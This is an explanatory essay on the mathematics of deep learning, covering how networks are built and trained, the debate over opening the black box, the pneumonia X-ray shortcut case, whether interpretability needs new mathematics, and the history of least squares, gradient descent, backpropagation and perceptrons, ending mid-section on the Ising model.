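# The mathematics of deep learning and whether theory can open the black box

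## How a neural network is built and trained, and what is hidden in it

The mathematics of deep learning is the attempt to explain how artificial neural networks work, using definitions and, where possible, proofs. These networks run today's chatbots, translation services, image recognisers and Go programs. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed series of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable constants. A procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants. It runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every constant slightly to reduce the error. A network is "deep" if it has many stages of calculation in a row.

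Deep learning took over image recognition after 2012, when a network named AlexNet clearly beat its rivals in a well-known contest. Petersen and Zech (2024) recall in their textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, that mathematicians at first agreed they did not understand why it worked so well, and could point to several reasons why it should not. Petersen and Zech think the field has matured since, but that many questions remain open.

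### The network as a function

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function, the activation function, to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula, however many layers it had.

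Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs. A layer turns the list of numbers h that it receives into σ(Wh + b), where W is the table of the layer's weights, b is the list of its biases and σ is the activation function. The last layer usually leaves out σ. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has 1,001,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers usually write θ for all the adjustable numbers in the network and f(x; θ) for the network itself, where x is the input. People loosely call everything in θ "the weights", including the biases. The architecture (how many layers, how wide, which σ) fixes a family of functions, and each setting of θ gives one function in that family.

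Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as they turn a particular input into an output. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with each input. For example, two patients' chest scans pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists; *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) puts the typical stack at dozens of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for each token, how much to draw on each of the tokens up to that point, and forms a sum in those proportions, which is how information about a noun can reach a later pronoun. A small feed-forward network of the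 kind described above then works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing list instead of replacing it, so that the list after a layer is, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the old list plus an attention term plus a feed-forward term. After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The output of the whole function is therefore a probability for each possible next token. (The proportions that attention computes often go by the name "attention weights", but they are activations: the model works them out afresh for each text.)

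### One training step by hand

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss and written L(θ), and a rule for changing θ. Nearly all deep learning uses some version of gradient descent, which calculates how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The new θ is θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of those rates and the learning rate η controls the length of the step.

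A simple example is a network with two weights and no biases, f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x). Both weights start at 0.5. The only training example has input x = 1 and target output 1. The loss is ½(f − 1)², and the learning rate is 0.1.

The ReLU receives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and passes it on, and w₂ halves it, so the output is 0.25. The loss is ½ × 0.75², or about 0.281, and the error f − 1 is −0.75. A small increase in w₂ raises the output at a rate of 0.5, the ReLU's output, so the loss changes at a rate of −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375. A small increase in w₁ raises the output at a rate equal to w₂, which is also 0.5, so the loss again changes at a rate of −0.375. Both weights should therefore increase, each to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.5375. The output is now 0.5375², about 0.289, and the loss has dropped to about 0.253.

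A second step takes the output to about 0.331 and the loss to about 0.223. Further steps bring both weights towards 1, where the output matches the target. Training a large network uses the same calculation on a larger scale. The loss is an average over many examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the rates in one pass from the output back to the input.

Even two weights show some of the difficulties of large networks. The rate for w₁ contains w₂ and vice versa, so neither weight moves independently. The starting point also matters. If w₁ begins at −0.5, the ReLU returns zero, so both rates are zero and training changes neither weight. If the weights begin at 1 and 0.25, the first output is 0.25 as before, but training ends near 1.25 and 0.80 instead of 1 and 1. Both endpoints compute the same function because only the product of the weights affects the output, so a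 value of 1.25 for w₁ can't be interpreted by itself. Petersen and Zech point out that it is typical for different weights to yield the same function, and that even different architectures can do so.

### Training data and new data

A network is meant to work on inputs it was not trained on, and a low training loss does not guarantee that it will. The trained two-weight network returns 1 for the input 1, 2 for the input 2, and 0 for the input −1. If the pattern behind the single training example was "the output equals the input", the network is right on every positive number but wrong on every negative one, even though its training loss is zero.

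Generalisation means good performance on data not used in training. To estimate it, engineers hold back part of their data as a test set. According to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, if the network does well on the test set, its makers accept it and usually deploy it. Otherwise they change settings such as the learning rate or the architecture and train again. Theorists define the goal as a low average loss over a probability distribution from which both the training data and all future data are assumed to come. Under that assumption, the test set is a fair sample of future data. Testing on held-back data cannot check whether real future data will come from the same distribution.

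### A glass box

Neural networks are known as black boxes, though how much outsiders can see of them varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through models whose weights anyone can download, to models whose code and training data are also public. The release of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a recent text-and-image model at the open end of this range, includes the final weights, major checkpoints from training, the training code and the datasets. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can look up any number in the model and the examples it was trained on, but cannot read off from them why the model gives the answers it does.

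In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies the mathematics of vision models, objects to the term "black box" and prefers "glass box": "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Most sciences can't measure their subjects this completely. The obstacle, they write, is complexity and not opacity, because the parts interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways. The two-weight example is already nonlinear and coupled, and the large systems that Simon and colleagues have in mind contain hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens.

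Stein and Raidl use the word "opacity" for much the same problem. Designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand it, so the opacity cannot be due to lack of access. They attribute it to feedback in the updates and to sensitivity to the starting weights and training data. They suspect that part of it is irreducible, because a method without these properties would no longer learn the way networks do. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful and expect to find regularities underneath the complexity. Both sides accept that everything is open to inspection, but they disagree about how much of the complexity can be explained by analysis.

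Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They explain this in terms of compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but no comparably short set of rules is known for Go. Attempts to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 free parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to read. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, whose arbitrary detail (balloons are made of rubber or foil,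 and clowns carry them) has no short summary. They leave room for a future "intermediate language" in which people could describe trained networks compactly.

### Three different questions

People who want to open the box are often asking different questions. The training question is why training produces a network that generalises, and how well that network will perform. The mechanism question is what computation a particular trained network carries out. The guarantee question is what anyone can promise about the network's behaviour on untested inputs. Stein and Raidl's distinction between "learning opacity" and "prediction opacity" roughly matches the training and mechanism questions. In an interview that Thomas (2021) reports in *Opening the black box*, the Berkeley statistician Peter Bartlett found it exciting, as mathematics, that simple gradient methods reliably reach good solutions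 to problems that ought to be very hard. On medical diagnosis, he complained that many methods lack an appropriate statistical confidence for each prediction, which is much closer to the guarantee question.

For the two-weight network, a short calculation gives all three answers. Training from positive starting weights drives the product w₁w₂ to 1. The trained network works by multiplying positive inputs by that product and returning zero for the rest. It is also guaranteed to return zero for every negative input. In a network of realistic size, we can have one of these answers without the others, and chest X-rays are a good example.

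Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (a different Zech from the textbook's), trained a network on X-rays from two American sources, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested it on X-rays from Indiana. They measured the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the two training sources and 0.815 on the Indiana scans. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

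A theory that predicted the score of 0.931 from the architecture, the data and the learning rule would have answered the training question, but it would not have shown what in the scans the network was responding to. The network was responding partly to which hospital a scan came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking scans by source alone gave a score of 0.861 on the pooled test. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans, so a good share of its pooled score must have come from telling the two sources apart. A second network, trained to do just that, was right more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that both sources had the same rate of pneumonia, the gap between the pooled score and the Indiana score disappeared, and a roughly tenfold difference in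 rates brought it back.

That is strong evidence about the mechanism, but all of it comes from outside the network. Nobody traced the calculation through the layers from pixels to hospital to diagnosis. In other cases, there isn't even outside evidence of how the network works. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that identified a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with 86.5% accuracy, and with 78.6% accuracy on photographs from a different centre. Clinicians know of no visible difference between male and female eyes in such photographs.

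Newer X-ray networks still have the problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that edits a real X-ray to add one chosen disease, and used it to test current networks, including large general-purpose ones. Adding a single condition raised the predicted probability of others; adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for hernia. The tool may have caused some of this, since for most conditions it also unintentionally added an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the edited images. But when Cooke and colleagues trained a network partly on edited images, the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it was real.

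Someone who traced the whole calculation would know that the pneumonia network mixes signs in the lungs with signs of the hospital, and could guess that it will do badly at a new hospital. Guaranteeing its behavior would take an argument that covers every scan in some stated set, including scans from machines that do not exist yet. More testing does not supply such an argument. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same misleading cues can be present in both the training hospitals and the outside ones, in which case a network that relies on them can still do well on the outside test. A guarantee can also leave other questions about the network unanswered. A proof that no brightness change of up to 1% in any pixel will flip a given diagnosis would be useful, but it could hold just as well for a network that relies on signs of the hospital as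 for one that relies on signs in the lungs.

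## The argument that interpretability and trust need new mathematics

Neither a test score nor a narrow proof settles whether a hospital should rely on something like the pneumonia network. Many mathematicians think that only a theory could, and that much of this theory does not exist yet. They seldom set out the whole argument, but its premises are roughly these:

1. People use neural networks where errors do serious harm.
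2. Relying on a network in such places takes better reasons than a good test score.
3. Those reasons have to come from a theory of how networks learn and compute.
4. Existing mathematics does not supply that theory.

If all four premises hold, interpretability and trust need new mathematics. The premise that people use networks where errors matter needs less defence than the other three, because hardly anyone disputes it. In the interviews that Thomas reports, Anders Hansen of Cambridge points out that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved automatic diagnosis by 2018. His colleague Carola Schönlieb names health care and automated driving as areas where it is a problem that nobody knows how the methods work.

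### Why a theory, and not just more testing

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compares machine learning with older kinds of engineering. Advances in control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, have helped engineers build aircraft and cars with a guaranteed, extremely low chance of failure. Modern machine learning has no similar guarantees, so many systems cannot be used without the risk that they will fail in an unfamiliar situation.

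Testing alone can hardly fill that gap. Suppose a regulator will accept one fatal failure in 100 million hours of driving. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is acceptable, this chance must be at most 0.05 when λ is the highest acceptable rate. That takes about 300 million hours without a fatal failure, or one car driving day and night for 34,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars could do it in about three and a half years, but the engineers would have to start again each time they retrained the network, and the result would cover only roads and weather like those in the test.

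The claim that the better reasons must come from a theory needs a separate argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and trials gave them good grounds to do so. The comparison is limited because patients' bodies stay much the same from year to year, while next year's networks may differ a lot from the ones people have tested.

Steam engines are the more popular comparison, and people draw different lessons from them. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues that the Industrial Revolution needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters, and that AI safety needs the same kind of understanding. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine as an example of technology preceding theory and helping to motivate it. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century before thermodynamics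 was developed. Inspections and construction codes also did much to stop boilers exploding. The history suggests that a theory can make a technology safer, but it doesn't show that safety requires one.

### What different people want explained

The argument varies with the question its supporters are asking. The mathematician Ingrid Daubechies addressed the training question in *Big Data's Mathematical Mysteries* (2015). Mathematicians had proved decades earlier that networks can produce all possible functions, but the proofs allowed for extremely large numbers of layers and neurons. Networks in use at the time had between two and two dozen layers. She concluded that none of the classical results came close to explaining why deep learning worked so well. Applied mathematicians, she wrote, work on the principle that if something mathematical works really well, there is a good mathematical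 reason for it, and people should be able to find it. That principle has served them well and gives them a reason to keep looking, but it is not evidence that an explanation of manageable size exists.

Schönlieb and Hansen organised a programme on the mathematics of deep learning at Cambridge's Isaac Newton Institute in 2021, with Peter Bartlett and Gitta Kutyniok. Their case mixes all three questions. Schönlieb complains that nobody understands why the results are so good, which is the training question, or how the methods work, which is closer to the mechanism question. Thomas adds a legal motive. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed ways to regulate the robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems, and a stronger mathematical foundation would give regulators a language for assessing those properties. Assessing robustness is part of the guarantee question. An explanation of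 why training usually works might do little to help a regulator decide about a particular scanner.

Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning theorist, ties the argument to the risks of AI in general. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023) quotes him as calling a fundamental mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk" as society comes to depend on the technology. He finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complex systems, or counter hostile ones, without understanding their principles. By theory he means finding precise measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do, and he explicitly does not mean proving rigorous theorems. He is optimistic because deep learning works on so many kinds of data, which suggests to him that it relies on fundamental patterns rather than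 lucky coincidences in each case. Belkin's aim is control, but the theory he describes is mostly about the training question, so someone would still have to work out what the general patterns imply for the behaviour of one deployed system.

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, which had appeared on the AI safety research site the Alignment Forum by February 2023, is mainly about the mechanism question. Its author observes that many people have put their hopes in reverse-engineering networks at a low level, and that the hard part will be doing this quickly and reliably for large models. The author thinks it plausible that this will require a much more developed general theory.

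The same post raises a serious objection to its own proposal. Finding correct statements and proofs is slow, and engineers change their methods so fast that theorists have trouble choosing what to study. Mathematicians often end up adding rigour to things that others have already noticed. The author hopes for better because abstractions in other fields have eventually proved useful in unexpected ways, and gives the example of algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. Students of the subject start with bookkeeping, such as writing the boundary of a triangle with corners a, b and c as the edge bc, minus the edge ac, plus the edge ab. With these signs, the boundary of the boundary is always zero. This rule leads to a way of detecting holes in shapes of any dimension, even though it looks remote from geometry. By analogy, early theorems about very simple networks could eventually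 help explain a chatbot, even if they look unrelated to one.

The analogy only helps if networks resemble the things that mathematics has described well. The post's author is unsure whether they do, because networks, unlike the laws of physics, are built by engineers. One commenter, who used to work in molecular systems biology, suggested that mathematics may describe networks about as well as it describes cells or ecosystems, where scientists can predict some large effects but few details. The post's author expects the work to take experienced researchers many years, and describes it as a bet that will succeed only if powerful AI is a long way off.

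### Learning mechanics

The most detailed plan for a theory is the one that Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers in all, published in April 2026. They call the theory "learning mechanics" because training resembles motion. Gradients move the weights much as forces move an object, and the weights settle where the loss is low. Simon and colleagues regard following every weight in a large model as all but hopeless. They look for laws about coarse quantities instead, as physicists relate the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature without tracking the molecules. They think such a theory is already emerging, and offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

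| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without activation functions | The harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom |
| Limits that make the mathematics simpler | Layers of infinite width | The ideal gas law, which assumes infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | A regular fall in test loss as models and datasets grow | The laws of Kepler and Boyle |
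| An understanding of training settings | Learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones | Scaling analysis |
| Behaviour that many systems share | Similar internal representations in different networks | The similar behaviour of different materials near a critical point |

The evidence is uneven. Theorists can solve the training of some networks exactly, under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights. These are larger versions of the two-weight network without its ReLU, which computes just w₁w₂x but whose weights still affect each other's training. They learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones too. For models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, however, Simon and colleagues say that each known solution covers only part of the behaviour and that no unified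 framework has emerged. The empirical laws are promising because they are regularities that a theory could explain, but they aren't yet explanations, just as Kepler's laws described planetary motion for most of a century before Newton explained it.

Simon and colleagues also list seven things they want from the finished theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the actual training procedure, and any assumptions made along the way should eventually follow from that procedure. It should be mathematical, making exact quantitative statements, and predictive, so that simple experiments can check it. It should be comprehensive enough to cover training, internal representations and final weights together, while leaving out most of the detail. It should be intuitive, and useful for reducing trial and error, designing datasets and supporting AI safety work. It should also be humble, with clear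 limits. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of large ones.

They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. This makes sense for the training question but leaves much of the guarantee question open. A theory could predict a diagnostic network's average error to three decimal places without ruling out a disastrous mistake on the next patient.

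Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into understandable parts, would be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics would be its physics. Theorists could make the assumptions of interpretability researchers precise and explain how mechanisms form during training. Interpretability researchers could give theorists phenomena to explain. Part of the safety benefit would be indirect. Simon and colleagues write that some regulation is probably necessary, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

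### Doubts about the programme

Simon and colleagues answered some of the objections they expected. *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong in the same month, summarises their answers and then disputes much of their optimism.

Some sceptics object that theorists have tried for decades and largely failed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent and that the effort so far is small compared with that in other sciences. This explains the shortage of results but gives no particular reason to expect more. Other sceptics think language models are too complex for any theory. Simon and colleagues answer that "local" theories could still explain parts of the models' behaviour, and that even basic theory can provide useful concepts for analysing them.

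Still others expect AI systems to do the work before people can. The reply is that this would be an argument against every human endeavour, that theory is already useful, that people will do research with AI's help for a period, and that understanding learning may help people oversee systems more capable than themselves. The reviewer finds this the weakest of the answers, mainly because of the claim that theory is already useful. The point about oversight seems stronger. Machine-written proofs may speed up the work, but someone still has to decide which statements are worth proving.

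The reviewer and the paper disagree most about how useful the theory is. Simon and colleagues say that theory has begun to guide how developers divide their computing power, how they carry training settings over from small networks to large ones, and how they design optimisers (the rules for updating weights). The reviewer replies that the field has mostly explained effects that people already knew about. The reviewer accepts the rules for carrying over settings as the notable exception, but thinks that engineers could have found them by experiment or from very simple models. Engineers who train language models have told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind has not helped them. This evidence is informal and comes from an unknown number of people, but they are the people the theory is supposed to help.

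The reviewer's other main criticism is that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues would probably accept this, since they leave such work to the "biologists". It still matters for the larger argument, because people who cite hospitals and self-driving cars usually have a particular network in mind, and learning mechanics could succeed completely without giving them what they asked for.

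A commenter on the review drew a different conclusion from the lack of practical results. The commenter argued that theorists now understand the learning process fairly well, so their trouble explaining the largest language models suggests that the complexity they haven't accounted for is in the data. In the commenter's view, the field lacks a theory of data. For instance, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out in advance, given only a way of scoring performance on each task.

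The reviewer was not persuaded. Experiments in 2016 had shown that networks can fit randomly assigned labels, from which nothing general can be learned, so it was already clear that a theory of generalisation must refer to the pattern in the data. Ten more years of sophisticated theory added little to that lesson. Advanced mathematics may not even be the best way to get useful results. The reviewer thinks toy models of superposition, in which a layer represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, have arguably achieved more than all the rest of deep learning theory. At least one leading AI company uses techniques developed from them.

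Both sides of this exchange appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases, averaged over every possible pattern. Take two unseen inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. There are four possible pairs of answers, and any pair of guesses gets one right on average across the four. A method can do better only if some patterns are more likely in the world and the method is biased towards those patterns. The commenter stressed the first condition, while the reviewer stressed the second and remarked that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data. Under the theorems, both conditions are necessary, which supports the view of Simon and colleagues that theories of data and of learning are complementary.

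The reviewer, the LessWrong user LawrenceC, soon softened his view. According to the aggregator PulseAugur's notice of his follow-up post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he found work on very wide and very deep networks more compelling after rereading the main papers and talking to colleagues. He now credited at least one tradition in the field with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. He still thought a theory that explains why networks generalise, and which features they learn, was far from established.

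### What would count as new mathematics

People who agree that a theory is missing may still disagree about whether it requires new mathematics. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* makes a harsh case against the existing tools, arguing that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions, takes the wrong limits, uses the wrong measures and has the wrong aims. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, by contrast, thinks that long-standing theory can explain how networks generalise.

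Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new mathematics. A commenter on *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* doubted that the field needs any, citing a well-known analysis of transformers that uses only tensor algebra, an established way of calculating with arrays of numbers. The post's author replied that a new theorem about matrices or finite sets, with new ideas in its proof, is new mathematics even if the objects are old. The commenter objected that physicists do this all the time and call it physics. If new theorems about old objects count as new mathematics, the argument's conclusion is fairly modest, since almost any substantial theory of networks would contain such theorems.

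"New mathematics" can also mean old fields newly applied. Daubechies allowed that the right framework might already exist in some area of pure mathematics but not have spread. In a Newton Institute interview, Kutyniok said that deep learning "basically requires all of mathematics" and that even algebraic geometers were entering the field, then said that it needs new mathematics. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), for example, uses category theory, a general language for structures and the maps between them, to describe both human users and models. Its hypothesis is that four symmetries determine which models a given user can interpret. Category theory dates from the 1940s, but this application and the proposed definition are new.

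In its most demanding sense, "new mathematics" means new concepts. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of interpretability, and existing attempts give little guidance on building an interpretable model. One informal proposal calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. But someone who knew only which hospital each scan came from could predict much of the pneumonia network's ranking without knowing anything about its internal calculation. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* also cites the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. If so, researchers could still define narrower notions for particular purposes.

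How much new mathematics is needed probably depends on the question. For the training question, Belkin wants a theory in the style of physics, as do Simon and colleagues, who expect progress to look more like the growth of a science than of a branch of mathematics. They have already made some progress with probability, linear algebra and statistical physics. The mechanism question seems to need new concepts more urgently, because nobody can prove a general theorem about the features in a network until someone defines what a feature is.

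Whether a guarantee needs new mathematics depends on its content. The promise about small brightness changes in a scan is easy to write as a formula with existing mathematics, though it may be hard to prove. Stating formally that a pneumonia diagnosis is correct would require a mathematical definition of what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, and people train networks to recognise pneumonia because they don't have one.

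## Where the mathematics of machine learning came from

History supports the idea that the right mathematics may already exist in another field. Astronomers, surveyors, physicists and brain researchers developed much of the mathematics used in today's neural networks, usually while working on other problems. Their work reached machine learning by four routes: the fitting of formulas to measurements, probability theory, logical models of the neuron, and the physics of magnets and gases.

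### Fitting formulas to measurements

In the 1790s, France decided to define the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. To find that distance, surveyors measured the line from Dunkirk through Paris to Barcelona in four stretches. The Earth is slightly flattened, so a degree of latitude gets longer towards the pole. Its length at latitude L is approximately z + y sin²L, where z is the length of a degree at the equator and y is the extra length at the pole. The four stretches give four equations for two unknowns, and no values of z and y satisfy them all because the measurements contain errors.

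The method of least squares picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, applied it to the French figures and found z to be about 28,227 and y about 541, in a surveyors' unit of roughly 12.78 feet. The resulting formula misses the four measured degrees by about 6, 12, 5 and less than 1 of these units. The loss for the two-weight network, ½(f − 1)², is also a squared error, multiplied by one half.

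Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805. Carl Friedrich Gauss published it in 1809 and claimed to have used it since 1795, which started a famous quarrel. Stigler looked for evidence of Gauss's claim in results that Gauss had published in 1799 from the same survey. One version of least squares gave exactly Gauss's distance from pole to equator, but no version that Stigler tried matched both that distance and Gauss's figure for the flattening of the Earth. He concluded that Gauss probably had the method first but had failed to convey its importance to anyone.

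Finding z and y takes a few lines of algebra because the formula is linear in both. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed another method for harder equations on 18 October 1847. He wanted to calculate the orbits of heavenly bodies, each described by six unknowns (Lemaréchal, 2012, *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*). He combined the equations into one function that is zero at a solution and positive elsewhere, then lowered it by what is now called gradient descent. If the function changes with the unknowns at rates X, Y, Z and so on, a step with learning rate η lowers it by approximately η(X² + Y² + Z² + …).

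For the first training step of the two-weight network, Cauchy's formula predicts that the loss will drop by 0.1 × (0.375² + 0.375²), or about 0.0281, and the actual drop is 0.0284. Cauchy was one of the most rigorous mathematicians of his century, but he only sketched why repeated steps should reach a minimum. He promised a fuller paper, but Lemaréchal thinks he never wrote it.

Gradient descent needs a rate for every weight. Changing the weights one at a time to measure their effects would take a billion extra runs for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation avoids these runs by working backwards from the loss with the chain rule of calculus, which goes back to Leibniz. In the two-weight network, the rates for both weights contain the error of −0.75, so backpropagation calculates it once and uses it for both. In a deep network, this kind of sharing saves a great deal of work. Griewank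 (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, uses the name "cheap gradient principle" for the result that calculating all the rates takes only a small multiple of the work of calculating the function once, however many variables it has.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the backward method in his 1970 master's thesis at Helsinki, as a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. According to Griewank, others had already found it while working on chemical engineering and electronic circuits. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* argues that a slight generalisation of what control theorists knew in the 1950s would have been enough to arrive at the method. It grants Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity", because his work did not influence neural network research.

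In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wider attention to backpropagation as a way to train neural networks. In its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Nobel Committee for Physics says they reinvented the method. The committee attaches more importance to their demonstration that it could train hidden layers, the layers between input and output, to perform tasks that networks without such layers cannot.

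### Probability and samples

Legendre offered least squares as a practical rule. Gauss's 1809 book was the first treatise to justify it by probability, according to Mathematical Reviews' *Gauss's first argument for least squares*. Suppose an error of size x has a probability proportional to e^(−x²/2s²), the bell curve, where s sets the width. If the errors are independent, the probability of the whole set is proportional to the product of these terms, which is largest when the sum of the squared errors is smallest. Historians have criticised the argument as circular, because Gauss derived the bell curve by assuming that the average of several measurements is the best estimate. Researchers still use the general idea when they train a language model, looking for the weights that make the observed data most probable. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives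 to the actual next token.

Thomas Bayes, in an essay published in 1763 after his death, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, from 1774, worked out how to reason from observations back to their causes. Under their rule, the odds of a cause after an observation are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier the observation is if the cause is present than if it is absent. For example, suppose a shadow on an X-ray is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The shadow raises the probability of pneumonia to about 84% at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the scans showed pneumonia, but to only about 11% at the NIH, where 1.2% did. By Bayes's rule, it was therefore correct for the pneumonia network to take account of the hospital when it scored scans from the mixture it was trained on, but this caused problems when people used the network somewhere with a different rate.

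In 1901, Karl Pearson worked out how to find the line or plane closest to a cloud of points in many dimensions. His method, now called principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most. It is still one of the first methods researchers try on a network's activations.

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied when success on a sample is good evidence of success in general. Suppose, for example, that a learner has 1,000 possible rules and picks one that fits all of 200 independent examples. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a chance of at most 0.95²⁰⁰ of fitting them all, so the chance that at least one such rule fits them all is at most 1,000 times that, or about 3.5%. Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the argument to infinite families of rules by counting the different ways a family can label a sample, but for modern networks these counts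 are usually too large for the argument to explain performance on new examples. In 1984, Leslie Valiant added the requirement that the learner finish its calculations in a reasonable time.

### Logic and neurons

In 1943, the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a model of the brain's neurons. Each unit in the model is either on or off, and it switches on when the weighted sum of the signals from other units reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, a unit computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1.

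The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed a learning machine called the perceptron in 1957. It had three layers of units for interpreting images, but training adjusted only the weights between the middle layer and the output. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) presented perceptrons as part of a theory of how the brain works.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) examined what perceptrons cannot do. The best-known example is the function "one or the other but not both" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Suppose a single unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be positive. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. The unit therefore wrongly switches on when both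 inputs are 1, so no amount of training can make it compute this function.

A network with a hidden layer can compute exclusive or (XOR). For inputs that are each 0 or 1, the formula ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. In 1969, researchers lacked an established way to train the hidden layer. The Nobel Committee says that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, published that year, led to a pause in funding for neural networks.

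### Magnets and memories

Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century work on gases led to the rule that the probability of finding a system at temperature T in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). The softmax function at the end of a language model uses the same formula, with scores in place of negative energies. In the 1920s, physicists applied the rule to the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose atoms each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours.

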